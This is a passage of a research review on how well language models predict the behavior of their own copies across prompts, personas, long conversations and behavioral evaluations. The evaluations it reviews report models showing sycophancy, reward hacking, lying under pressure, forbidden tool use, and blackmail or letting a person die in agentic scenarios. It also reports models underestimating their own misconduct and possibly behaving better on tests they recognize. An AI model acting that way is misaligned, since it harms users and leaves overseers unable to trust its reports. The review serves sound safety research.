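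If two copies win by making the same choice, it doesn't matter how many levels each one simulates. Suppose the model chooses blue by default. A copy that predicts this also chooses blue, and every further level gives the same result. If the copies win only by choosing differently, the answer alternates from level to level. A copy that predicts blue chooses red, and a copy that predicts red chooses blue. Two copies with identical prompts will tend to stop at the same level, so they will tend to make the same choice and lose.

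Random sampling lets copies with the same prompt give different answers, but not reliably. If two copies choose between blue and one other color, and each independently picks blue with probability 0.9, they match 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time. Any shared preference makes them more likely to match. With two options, they can differ at most half the time unless something in their prompts tells them apart.

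Experiments with copies fit this analysis fairly well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model that knew they were playing against a copy and could not communicate. It compared their scores with those from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In most kinds of two-player game, the commercially hosted models and several open ones scored above this baseline. Open models scored below it in games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, and in one where the players want to meet but prefer different places. Team games were much harder, and most models scored below the baseline when each player had three options.

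Copies can do well in a matching game without simulating each other if they prefer the same option. People can also coordinate without simulation when one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options, now called focal points, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. To test whether copies predict each other, a researcher could ask the same models to pick an option without mentioning a partner. If their choices matched just as often, their success in the game would not be evidence of prediction.

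Binder and colleagues tested whether copies of GPT-4o could coordinate on the same answer. The model scored −0.05 before self-prediction training and 0 afterward, which they still consider low. The training used questions about single short answers, with no partner whose choice depended on the model's own.

The clue-guessing task of Naphade and colleagues also requires one instance to anticipate another, because the instance that writes the ten clues has to judge which word a new instance will infer from them. But ten clear clues would let almost any capable reader find the word. The printed prompt forbids only the word itself, although the paper's description also rules out synonyms and antonyms. The scores, all above 90%, therefore show that the clues were clear, but they are little evidence that the model predicted its copy in particular. Showing that would require a copy to guess more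 words from the model's clues than an equally capable different model could, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for such a difference.

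## Predicting a copy that has been given a different prompt

Self-simulation can fail when the copy's context leads it to answer differently from the predictor. For example, a shop's assistant may have a system prompt that discourages refunds, while the instance predicting its replies has no such instruction.

### Projection error

Suppose the predictor has context *c* and the copy has context *d*. Projection error is the accuracy the predictor loses by reporting what it would do in *c* instead of what the copy would do in *d*.

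In the refund example, the predictor itself would grant a certain refund with probability 0.9 and refuse it with probability 0.1. The copy grants it with probability 0.2 and refuses it with probability 0.8. If the predictor reports its own likeliest answer, "grant", it is right 20% of the time. If it knew the copy's probabilities, it would say "refuse" and be right 80% of the time. In general, if *k* is the likeliest answer in context *c*,

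projection error = max *p*ᵢ(*d*) − *p*ₖ(*d*)

which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here. If the copy instead granted the refund 60% of the time, "grant" would be the likeliest answer in both contexts and projection would cost nothing. But a predictor that reported its own refund rate would still be 30 points too high.

A model can predict its copy by projection, which means assuming the copy will answer as the model itself would. If the model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, projection fails on exactly the prompts where the copy's different context changes the answer, so it causes few errors when the context rarely matters.

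### What the predictor knows about the copy's prompt

A predictor given the copy's full prompt could in principle avoid projecting its own behavior onto the copy by simulating the copy on that prompt, but its own instructions remain in its context and may influence the simulation. A predictor given only a description, such as "a customer-service bot with a strict returns policy", must also infer the prompt's actual instructions. A predictor told only that the prompts differ can do no better than average its predictions over likely prompts.

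Suppose half of a shop's copies have the system prompt that discourages refunds and grant 20% of requests, while the other half have no instruction about refunds and grant 90%. The refund rate across all copies is then 55%. A predictor that isn't told which kind of copy it is predicting should always predict "grant", and will be right 55% of the time. A predictor given the prompt can predict "refuse" for the first kind and "grant" for the second, and will be right 85% of the time. With a description that identifies the kind correctly in 80% of cases, it would be right 71% of the time.

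A predictor that has no refund instruction and gives its own choice as the copy's would also predict "grant" every time and score 55%. If a test hides the copy's prompt, this mistake gets the same score as a sensible guess, at least with these numbers.

### A benchmark of edited prompts

The largest set of results comes from Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, in which the predictor sees the copy's full prompt. They tested 18 models on questions from four existing datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short Python programs), WildGuardTest (harmful and harmless requests) and BBQ (questions designed to reveal social bias). Each run used 25 questions per dataset, and the results are averages over five runs.

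Many of the tasks involve one of 17 edits to the prompt. One edit adds a hint that the correct answer is 42, and another asks for a print statement in the program. A third claims that a kidnapper will kill the user's family unless the model helps within five minutes.

The table gives the skill of three open models on each of the benchmark's nine tasks, before any training in self-prediction. Skill is the improvement over a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer.

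| What the model has to provide | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an edit will change its answer | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Which part of the prompt affects it most | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| How likely its answer is to be correct | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
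| The confidence it stated when it answered | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| How often its output has a given feature | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Its full output | +0.17 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| An edit that would change its answer | +0.49 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Average | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.08 |

The averages depend heavily on the last two tasks, where the rule scores zero by definition. A model can predict its full output by answering the prompt. To change its answer to an arithmetic problem, it can change one of the numbers, which would change any competent solver's answer too. The model is told to make a small edit, but the score depends only on whether the answer changed. Without these two tasks, the averages are about −0.10, −0.01 and −0.03. Some of the negative values reflect malformed replies, which receive the worst possible score.

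DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the 18 models, had an average skill of +0.147 across nine tasks. If it did as well as Qwen3 8B on the last two tasks, its average on the other seven would be only about +0.04.

Stronger models did not consistently rank higher. Some smaller and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the strongest at predicting whether an edit would change the answer. Letting models reason before answering helped in some families and hurt in others. Rewording the question had little effect, changing the average raw score by at most 0.02 for six leading models.

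### How the benchmark measures a changed answer

To decide whether an edit changes a model's answer, Zeng and colleagues sample answers to the original and edited prompts and compare the most common answer to each. For programs, which have no single final answer, they compare a feature such as whether the code uses a loop. They measure how often the edit changes the answer by pairing every answer to the original prompt with every answer to the edited one and calculating the share of pairs that differ.

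The comparison of 18 models used only one answer per prompt to save money. The temperature was set to zero where possible, but the Anthropic and OpenAI services force a temperature of 1 when a model reasons before answering. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, and the edit doesn't affect it, two single answers will still differ 18% of the time by chance. No predictor could predict these chance differences, so using single answers lowers the noise ceiling for models run at temperature 1.

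Zeng and colleagues found that changing the temperature or the number of answers made little difference to the average skill of Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama's average was already about zero, so we can learn little from this check about models with some skill.

Sampling only one answer also produces ties when models choose among three edits. If none of the edits changes that answer, the benchmark accepts any choice as correct. This may help explain why six leading models had an average raw score of 0.92 on this task, compared with 0.76 when predicting whether a particular edit would change the answer. The baseline rule benefits from the same ties, so the high raw score doesn't necessarily show much skill.

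### How the forecasts go wrong

Projection can happen even when the predictor sees both prompts, as in the example where GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to foresee a wrong answer. In the problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, or 498 pounds, so their total weight is 623 pounds. The misleading statement was "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb." With this statement in the prompt, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always answered 622, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the wrong total in only three of ten runs.

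Opus also predicted no change, and all three models explained that they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem. Opus was right, since 623 remained its most common answer. The models made the same forecast but behaved differently, so the forecasts did not show which of them would follow the note.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini noticed the contradiction when they solved the edited problem, but they usually took the note as an instruction to use the recorded weight. When they predicted a copy's behavior, they dismissed the note as an error. The forecasting prompt may have encouraged this by showing the two versions side by side and describing the note as extra content. If so, the models reported how they judged the note in that context, rather than how a copy would treat it when shown only the edited problem.

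Zeng and colleagues also describe several failures of Claude Opus 4.7, chosen as illustrations. In one, Kalinda adds 4 pieces a minute to a 360-piece puzzle and her mother adds 2, and the model has to say how many hours they need. The prompt also includes a request to give a smaller number than the calculated one. Opus predicted that removing this request would change its answer most. But it answered "1", the calculated number, in all five runs, both with the request and without it. Removing the need to convert minutes to hours changed all five answers.

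Opus made the opposite mistake with a programming problem, predicting that an edit would have no effect when it did. The original prompt was to write a function that returns the largest item in a list, and two of five programs used an explicit loop. The edit was a request for three variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Opus reasoned that these names didn't require a loop, but all five new programs used one.

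In both cases Opus seems to have reasoned about what the instructions meant, but the copy's behavior depended on details a careful reader would consider less important. Opus's overconfident forecast about built-in functions, described earlier, fits this pattern. Opus mentioned the alternative of comparing values by hand but treated it as rare.

The predictor can also have information that the copy lacks. One question was about which of two shoppers was uninterested in fashion. The forecasting prompt revealed the listed answer, and Opus estimated a 0.6 probability that it would choose that answer. Its copies, which hadn't seen the listed answer, said in all five runs that there was not enough information.

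Some of the measured effects were very small. For a question about substances bodybuilders abuse, Opus predicted that a warning to assume the worst would make it refuse. The warning caused no refusals in five runs, while a request for a particular output format caused one. The benchmark therefore counted the formatting request as the correct choice, but five more runs could easily have given a different result.

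### Pressure from the user

A user can also change the copy's context by challenging its answer. In the "Are you sure?" test by Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%) after both had trained on examples of Llama's behavior. They also tested predictions of whether an opinion in the prompt would influence a model, and again found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

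The two-point difference is too small to show that GPT-4o is the better predictor. With 1,000 test questions, for example, each score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. But Llama showed no self-advantage here, whereas it had a large one on the short-answer tasks.

One possible reason is that both models used information available to any capable reader. A model is probably more likely to change its answer on a hard question, and many models tend to find the same questions hard. In Ackerman's game, models also changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first. If difficulty explains most of Llama's behavior, having Llama's weights would do little to help a model predict it.

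This task may also require too many steps for self-simulation. Llama would have to work out its first answer, work out its reply to the challenge with that answer in the conversation, and compare the two, without writing anything down. If it couldn't do this, it would have to rely on patterns in the training examples, which GPT-4o also had. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues had found that most models could not beat the baseline on this question.

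Two experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, a researcher could train a simple predictor only on how many other models answer each question correctly. If it also scored about 75%, question difficulty would be enough to explain the result. In the second, Llama could write out both answers before making its forecast. If it then predicted itself better than GPT-4o did after also writing out both answers, the length of the simulation was probably the obstacle.

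For now, the result suggests that a developer who wants to know when a model will give in to pressure can ask another capable model that has learned from the first model's record. Blandfort and Pawar report a similar pattern in predicting how often a model behaves in a certain way. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's rates at least as well as the target model's own answers did.

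### Different system prompts and personas

A system prompt often gives a copy a persona, such as a doctor or a pirate. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks with and without personas. The tasks came from real users' role-play conversations, extended with simulated turns. With personas, the models gave more expert answers that followed procedures more closely, but every model's accuracy in following strict instructions fell, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

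If a model without a persona used the exact rate at which it follows such instructions as its forecast for a copy with a persona, the forecast would be 17 to 30 percentage points too high. Ji and colleagues didn't ask the models for forecasts, so this range is calculated from the measured behavior.

A predictor can also overestimate how much a persona changes a copy's behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Anandkumar and Alvarez, 2025) found that giving models a persona changed their self-reported personality as intended, but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior. Suppose a "cautious" persona lowers the rate at which a copy takes risks from 40% to 38%. A predictor that relies on the label might forecast 10%, while one that ignores the persona would forecast 40% and be much closer.

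These results are compatible if personas affect some kinds of behavior much more than others. Ji and colleagues measured how models carried out tasks, while Anandkumar and Alvarez looked at behavior related to personality traits. In that case, predicting a copy well requires information about both its persona and which behaviors that persona changes.

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how familiar a model's own text is to it when its persona changes. They had Llama 3.1 70B write text under one persona, then read it under the same persona or a different one. The model was least uncertain about the next token when the personas matched, especially when both were the default assistant.

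*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that this unfamiliarity fades. When a model in its default assistant role reads text written under another persona, each token is at first more surprising than it would be with matching prompts, but the surprise declines as the model reads more. A few samples of a copy's writing might therefore help a predictor more than the name of the copy's persona, although the experiment measured surprise at existing text, not forecasts of behavior.

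No direct test has turned up in which a model under one system prompt or persona predicts a copy under another. Such a test could place both the predictor and the copy in each of two contexts, *c* and *d*. If *A*(*c*, *d*) is the accuracy of a predictor in *c* about a copy in *d*, then

matching advantage = [*A*(*c*, *c*) + *A*(*d*, *d*) − *A*(*c*, *d*) − *A*(*d*, *c*)] / 2

The matching advantage measures how much a predictor gains from having the same context as its copy, after removing the effect of contexts that make prediction easier in general. In the refund example, predictors that always assume the copy will act as they would score 0.9 and 0.8 when the contexts match, and 0.2 and 0.1 when they don't. Their matching advantage, the difference between the two averages, is 0.7. Predictors that take full account of the copy's prompt would have a matching advantage of zero. Repeating the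 test with predictors given the copy's full prompt, a description of it, or only the fact that the prompts differ would show how much each kind of information helps.

### Long conversations

A copy's context also changes as its conversation grows, even if its system prompt stays the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews evidence that models gradually move away from the personality their developers specified. In a 2024 experiment it cites, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Other work it reviews found more drift in conversations with vulnerable users and ones where the model reflected on itself. A model in a new conversation would miss these changes if it assumed that such a copy would behave as it does.

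How hard drift is to predict depends on whether it keeps growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) compares models' behavior with that of a reference model in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. The difference leveled off, and reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which it settled.

Suppose each turn raises the rate at which a copy breaks an instruction by 2 percentage points, while 20% of the earlier increase disappears. The total increase approaches 2/0.2 = 10 points. It is about 6.7 points after five turns and 9.9 after 20. Beyond 20 turns, a predictor hardly needs to know how long the conversation has been. Without any recovery, the increase would be 40 points after 20 turns and would continue to grow.

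In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people attempted this kind of forecast by predicting which traits Llama would show as a conversation continued. Displays based on Llama's internal activity improved their predictions. The experiment covered only short interactions, and language models judged which traits Llama had shown.

In no known comparable test does a model predict how a copy's behavior will drift late in a long conversation. Zeng and colleagues used predictions about multi-turn conversations as training data, but their benchmark doesn't cover such conversations, long contexts, tools or memory.

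### When the copy believes it is another model

A single line in the system prompt can tell a copy that it is a different model. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied how this affects a model's preferences. They gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. The score is the share of choices that favor the model's own name, so 50% means no preference.

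On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favored their own names. When the researchers reached GPT-4o through its API, the connection that software developers use, the preference disappeared. They suspected that GPT-4o couldn't identify itself there without the website's system prompt, which appears to tell it that it is ChatGPT. When asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "Claude 2.0".

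They then added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true identity or a rival's:

| GPT-4o's context | Choices favoring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| API, no identity given | 52.7% |
| API, told it is ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| API, told it is Gemini | 0.2% |

The preference followed the assigned identity in all but one of the comparisons between model names. In the exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Gemini over GPT 98.9% of the time when told its true identity and 55.6% of the time when told it was GPT. The second figure is not significantly different from no preference. The effect also appeared with a fictional identity, "Kingo". It extended to the companies that make the models and, less consistently, to their chief executives.

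Projection could fail almost completely in this case. If GPT-4o had been told that it was ChatGPT and projected its preference onto a copy told that it was Gemini, it would predict a rate of 94.3%, while the measured rate was 0.2%. A predictor could avoid most of this error without special knowledge of its own weights, by reading the copy's system prompt and applying the simple rule that models favor the name they have been given. But if it saw only the list of words, it could not tell which name the copy would favor.

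Lehr and colleagues measured preferences and did not ask models to predict their own behavior. I found no test of whether a false identity makes a model worse at predicting its copy. If GPT-4o is told it is Gemini, it might use what it has learned about Gemini to answer a question about what "you" would do. If it simulates its own answer instead, the name should matter less. A researcher could give the predictor a true identity, a false one or none, keep the copy's prompt the same, and ask about situations in which GPT-4o and Gemini behave differently. The results would show whether the predictions match GPT-4o's behavior or Gemini's.

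## Predicting how a copy behaves across many situations

In a September 2026 preprint, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict how often they show a given behavior across many situations, using nine behavioral evaluations and fifteen prediction methods. They conclude that a model's account of its own behavior mostly describes AI assistants in general.

### The evaluations and the models

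Each evaluation has several conditions, which are kinds of situation, and a measured rate for each one.

| Evaluation | Behavior | What a condition is | Conditions in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | Exam subject | 23 |
| Capability | Answering correctly | Exam subject | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | Exam subject | 23 |
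| DiscrimEval | Favoring some people over others in decisions such as loans | Decision topic and demographic group | 33 |
| MASK | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Topic and style of prompt | 9 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | Work scenario | 10 |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that an airline forbids | Customer request | 7 |
| τ² transfer | Handing the customer over to a human | Customer request | 7 |
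| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting a person die | Combination of scenario, goal and threat | 24 |

Six of the models are small or mid-sized, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other three are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Blandfort and Pawar ran each of these three with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries from six labs.

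They divided the conditions of eight evaluations into a development set and a test set. They chose the best settings for each method on the development set, then froze those settings and scored the test set once. They used agentic misalignment only as a final test. Before scoring, they wrote down thirteen results they expected. Nine came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

The main score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, averaged over combinations of model and evaluation. A forecast that is the same for every condition counts as a correlation of zero. The average excludes 15 of the 108 combinations, six because the measured rates were too noisy and nine because the model never showed the behavior. Seven of those nine involve Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, so the study provides little evidence about the worst behavior of the safest models.

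### One condition of the sycophancy evaluation

In the astronomy condition, for example, the model answers 20 multiple-choice questions, and after each correct answer the user insists that a different option is right. If the model answers 16 correctly and then abandons four of those answers, its measured rate is 4/16, or 25%.

To get a forecast from a description alone, the researchers explain the situation and ask in how many of 100 such cases the model would change its answer. The generic-agent question is the same but refers to a capable AI assistant instead. In Blandfort and Pawar's printed example, Llama 3.3 70B answers 0% to both.

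A second method also shows the model its measured rates in other subjects. A third shows it the actual questions and the user's objections. The model then estimates how likely it is to change its answer on each item, and the average of these estimates is the forecast for the subject.

The researchers repeated this for every subject and compared the forecasts with the measured rates. Llama's forecasts from the exact items correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average rate at which the other models changed their answers, which uses no forecasts from Llama, correlated more strongly, at +0.37.

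### What more information adds

Over all nine evaluations, models predicted their own rates better when they had more information, but even the best of these forecasts were weak.

| Information available | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description only | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Description only | Other models, about themselves | +0.10 |
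| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody; the forecast is their average | +0.53 |

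A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in measured rates (0.24²). Measurement noise explains part of the weak correlation, but the typical forecast from exact items reached only 27% of its noise ceiling.

The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which might be a better forecaster than some of the models it analyzed. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six, on the development set. Models scored +0.24 when predicting their own behavior from their own record and +0.25 when predicting one another's. A record of past behavior therefore helped a model predict itself about as much as it helped other models predict it.

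The difference between asking about a generic agent and asking about "you" is too small to establish that the generic question is better. With exact items, the 95% interval for the advantage of asking about "you" runs from −0.10 to +0.03, which limits how much a model could gain from being asked about itself.

The +0.35 for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is. It comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. If ten models' answers each correlated at 0.25 with the target's behavior and at 0.46 with one another, their average would correlate with it at

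0.25 × √(10 / (1 + 9 × 0.46)) ≈ 0.35

So the average could beat the target's own answers even if no single model did.

The +0.53 comes from running the other models under the same conditions. It indicates how much of their behavior the models share, but a developer facing a new kind of situation may not have results from other models.

When models worked from a description, they did better if they only had to choose which of two situations made the behavior more likely. This paired comparison reached +0.22, almost as high as direct forecasts made with the exact items. On PropensityBench, every model always answered 0% when asked directly, but the paired comparison still reached +0.21. Some models can evidently rank situations by how likely the behavior is, even when they will not or cannot state the rates.

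Blandfort and Pawar also tried forecasting the target model's behavior by observing it in similar situations, which another model invented from the description. This method required the most resources and scored only +0.14 overall, though it scored +0.56 on agentic misalignment. The agentic misalignment score fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer also saw the real test prompts, because the new scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led to misconduct. Running a copy reliably predicts its behavior only if the test situation recreates the features of the real one that affect that behavior.

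### Whose behavior the answers describe

A model might answer a question about AI agents in general by working out what it would do itself. It would then be using the same self-knowledge it uses to answer a question about its copy, so equal scores on the two questions would not show that the model lacks self-knowledge.

To check, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself with the behavior of every model. With the exact items, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of +0.02. The +0.27 is higher than the +0.24 in the table, apparently because this comparison omits constant forecasts. If the answers came mainly from accurate self-simulation, they should have matched the model's own behavior much better than other models' behavior wherever the models differ.

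The development data contained a trace of self-simulation. When a model was shown the exact exam questions and asked how well another model, identified by name, would do, its answers correlated at +0.28 with its own results and at +0.21 with the other model's. This resembles the projection error described earlier. But the self-advantage on the Capability evaluation shrank from +0.17 in the development data to +0.03 in the final test, so the trace may be mostly chance.

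The original generic-agent question also had a different introduction from the self question, and both questions described the situation in terms of "you". The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. With exact items, the scores on the development set were +0.37 for the self question and +0.38 for the generic one.

### How much there was to know about each model

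How much a self-advantage of only +0.02 means depends on how much the models' behavior differs. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this by

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*_pool / ceiling)²

where *r*_pool is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. Dividing it by the noise ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without measurement noise. Squaring the result gives the share of real variation that the other models' average explains, and the rest is specific to the model.

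For example, suppose *r*_pool is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.80. The ratio is 0.75 and its square is 0.56, so the model-specific share is 0.44.

On Capability, the share of variance specific to each model is only about 0.04, because models mostly find the same exam subjects hard. Without noise, the other models' average would correlate with a model's results at √0.96, or about 0.98. That leaves almost no room for a self-advantage, so not finding one there means almost nothing. The share is about 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for τ² transfer, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and 0.97 for τ² policy.

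A null result is more informative when the share is high, provided the rates are well measured. τ² policy has only seven conditions in the final test, and the correlation between two unrelated sets of seven numbers has a standard error of about 0.4, so the estimated share is uncertain. On this evaluation, the other models' average correlated with behavior at −0.09 in the final test but at +0.32 in the development data.

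The two τ² evaluations are also where the self question did better than the generic one, by 0.20 in each. This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because the other models' answers about themselves did about as well as the target's own. The two results are also not independent, since both evaluations score the same recorded conversations.

DiscrimEval offers firmer evidence because it has 33 conditions and a high model-specific share, and the forecaster sees everything the target will see. The self question and the generic question both scored +0.26, and other models' answers scored +0.29. Five of the twelve entries were excluded because their rates were too noisy. The other seven had much model-specific behavior to predict, but asking the model about itself did not improve the predictions over the generic question.

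The share is an upper limit because a model may be unable to report some of the stable ways it differs from others.

### The favorable bias

On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, models forecast lower rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference averaged 15 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 19). With the exact items, it was 9 points.

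On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, self-forecasts from a description were 7 points higher than generic ones, so the low self-forecasts elsewhere are not a general habit of giving low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted beforehand that models would underestimate their own rates, but they added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

A model apparently tends to state a policy ("I would not") and give 0% when asked about itself, but is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. In the development data, 72% of self-forecasts from a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% of generic forecasts.

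The models forecast less reward hacking when the behavior was described more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast an average rate of 75% when the description was vague, but 0% when it specified that the behavior was choosing a wrong answer to earn points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast fell from 44% to 8%. The measured behavior was the same under both descriptions.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about agents in general rather than about "you" because the generic question is less biased, which is true on average but not for every behavior. Forecasts from a description were on average 19 points too low for "you" and 7 points too low for agents in general. For reward hacking, they were 2 points too low for "you" and 31 points too high for agents in general. Ignoring direction, the average error was 25 points for "you" and 27 for agents in general. The generic question therefore reduces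 the average underestimate of misconduct without making individual forecasts more accurate.

### Larger models and reasoning

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for frontier models over smaller ones in predicting their own behavior on four text-based evaluations. They limited the comparison to these evaluations because several of the frontier models almost never misbehaved in the agentic ones. Frontier models' forecasts from a description were better by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With exact items, frontier models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32.

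The interval is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. The researchers had hoped to show that any advantage was below 0.05, but they could only report that they detected none. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to forecast better from a description (a correlation of +0.48), but chance would produce a trend this strong about one time in eight.

Reasoning improved GPT-5.5's item-based self-forecasts by 0.06 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 0.19, but slightly worsened Claude Sonnet 5's. It improved the generic forecasts of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek more, by 0.26 and 0.28. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped these two models judge the test items rather than recognize their own tendencies. All three models used a low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning could give a different result.

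### How firm the conclusion is

In most of the agentic evaluations, the forecaster saw only the opening state of a long interaction, so a poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of foreseeing twenty more steps rather than a lack of self-knowledge. This explanation is less convincing for agentic misalignment, where the forecaster saw the full instructions and all the emails. Models still mostly forecast 0% there, although measured rates in the lethal scenarios reached 85%.

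There is also some evidence that self-forecasts contain information that the other models' behavior doesn't. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the partial correlation between forecast and behavior, which measures how much the two still vary together after removing what the cross-model average explains. The correlation was +0.12 for item-based self-forecasts (interval +0.05 to +0.20), and most of it came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy.

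That signal may not be self-knowledge. A model might read the test items carefully and notice something that is relevant to all models but missing from this average. The gain was also hard to use. On the development data, the cross-model average alone scored +0.61, while a forecast that learned to combine it with the model's own answers scored +0.56.

On sycophancy, some models rated themselves steadiest in the subjects where they gave in most. Their answers are informative, but misleading if taken at face value. The researchers used some subjects to learn whether to reverse the ratings, then applied the result to other subjects. This correction improved one form of paired comparison from +0.23 to +0.35 but slightly worsened most other methods.

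The evaluations are public, so a model may recognize one and behave better than it would in real conversations. Its forecast might then be right about those conversations but wrong about the test. However, a model whose training data describes a test should be better able to predict its own results on it. The study cannot separate these effects. It is also very recent and not yet peer-reviewed, though the researchers have released the code and measurements needed to check it.

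### When stated preferences predict behavior

Other work seems to suggest the opposite. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states when asked general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios. A developer can use a stated preference as a forecast, though it isn't one, by assuming that copies will act on it.

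Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They used five frontier models from two providers, identified only by letters, and 72 possible donation recipients. To measure each model's preferences, they took all 2,556 pairs of recipients and asked which of the two had the more positive impact on the world. They then measured behavior in separate queries, so the copy that acted had a different context from the copy that stated the preference.

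The models' stated preferences closely predicted their advice. When a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to, the ranking implied by a model's advice correlated with its stated ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

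The link was much weaker for tasks that did not involve judging the recipients. Slama and colleagues had models answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who promised to donate the prize. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, but the effect was tiny. One of them scored 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. A third model tended to do slightly worse for recipients it preferred, the opposite of what one would predict from its preferences, and it also refused more often when they would get the money.

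They found no effect on tasks that required tools or on cybersecurity challenges, but that part of the study was too small to detect a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for longer or shorter in an agentic task depending on who would receive the donation. The two findings are compatible because a model can try for longer without solving more tasks.

The high correlations for advice are less surprising because the questions are so similar. Asking which recipient does more good is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation, so a model with consistent opinions will answer both alike. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict behavior that resembles the question much less, such as giving in to an objection.

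Slama and colleagues did not control for generic knowledge, so their study doesn't show whether one model's stated preferences would have predicted another model's advice equally well. They did check that models could rank the recipients alphabetically and that this order was unrelated to the models' preferences, and they ran the reading questions without naming a recipient. These controls show that the rankings are meaningful.

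They might have. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, about an experiment with similar methods, found that preferences were "generally pretty similar across models". Suppose the stated rankings of models A and B correlate at 0.90, and B's stated ranking correlates with B's advice at 0.96. A's ranking must then correlate with B's advice at no less than

0.90 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.74

and the likeliest value is around 0.86. Asking B about itself would add something, but most of the predictive power would come from opinions the two models share. The data already collected would be enough to test this, by correlating each model's preferences with every other model's advice.

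Consistent preferences can also fail to influence behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the choices of seven models predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy on average, but the same preferences did not reliably work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences the models had stated in advance to predict how the final round of several games would turn out. The most consistent errors were about how much money the model itself won.

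### How the answer options change the result

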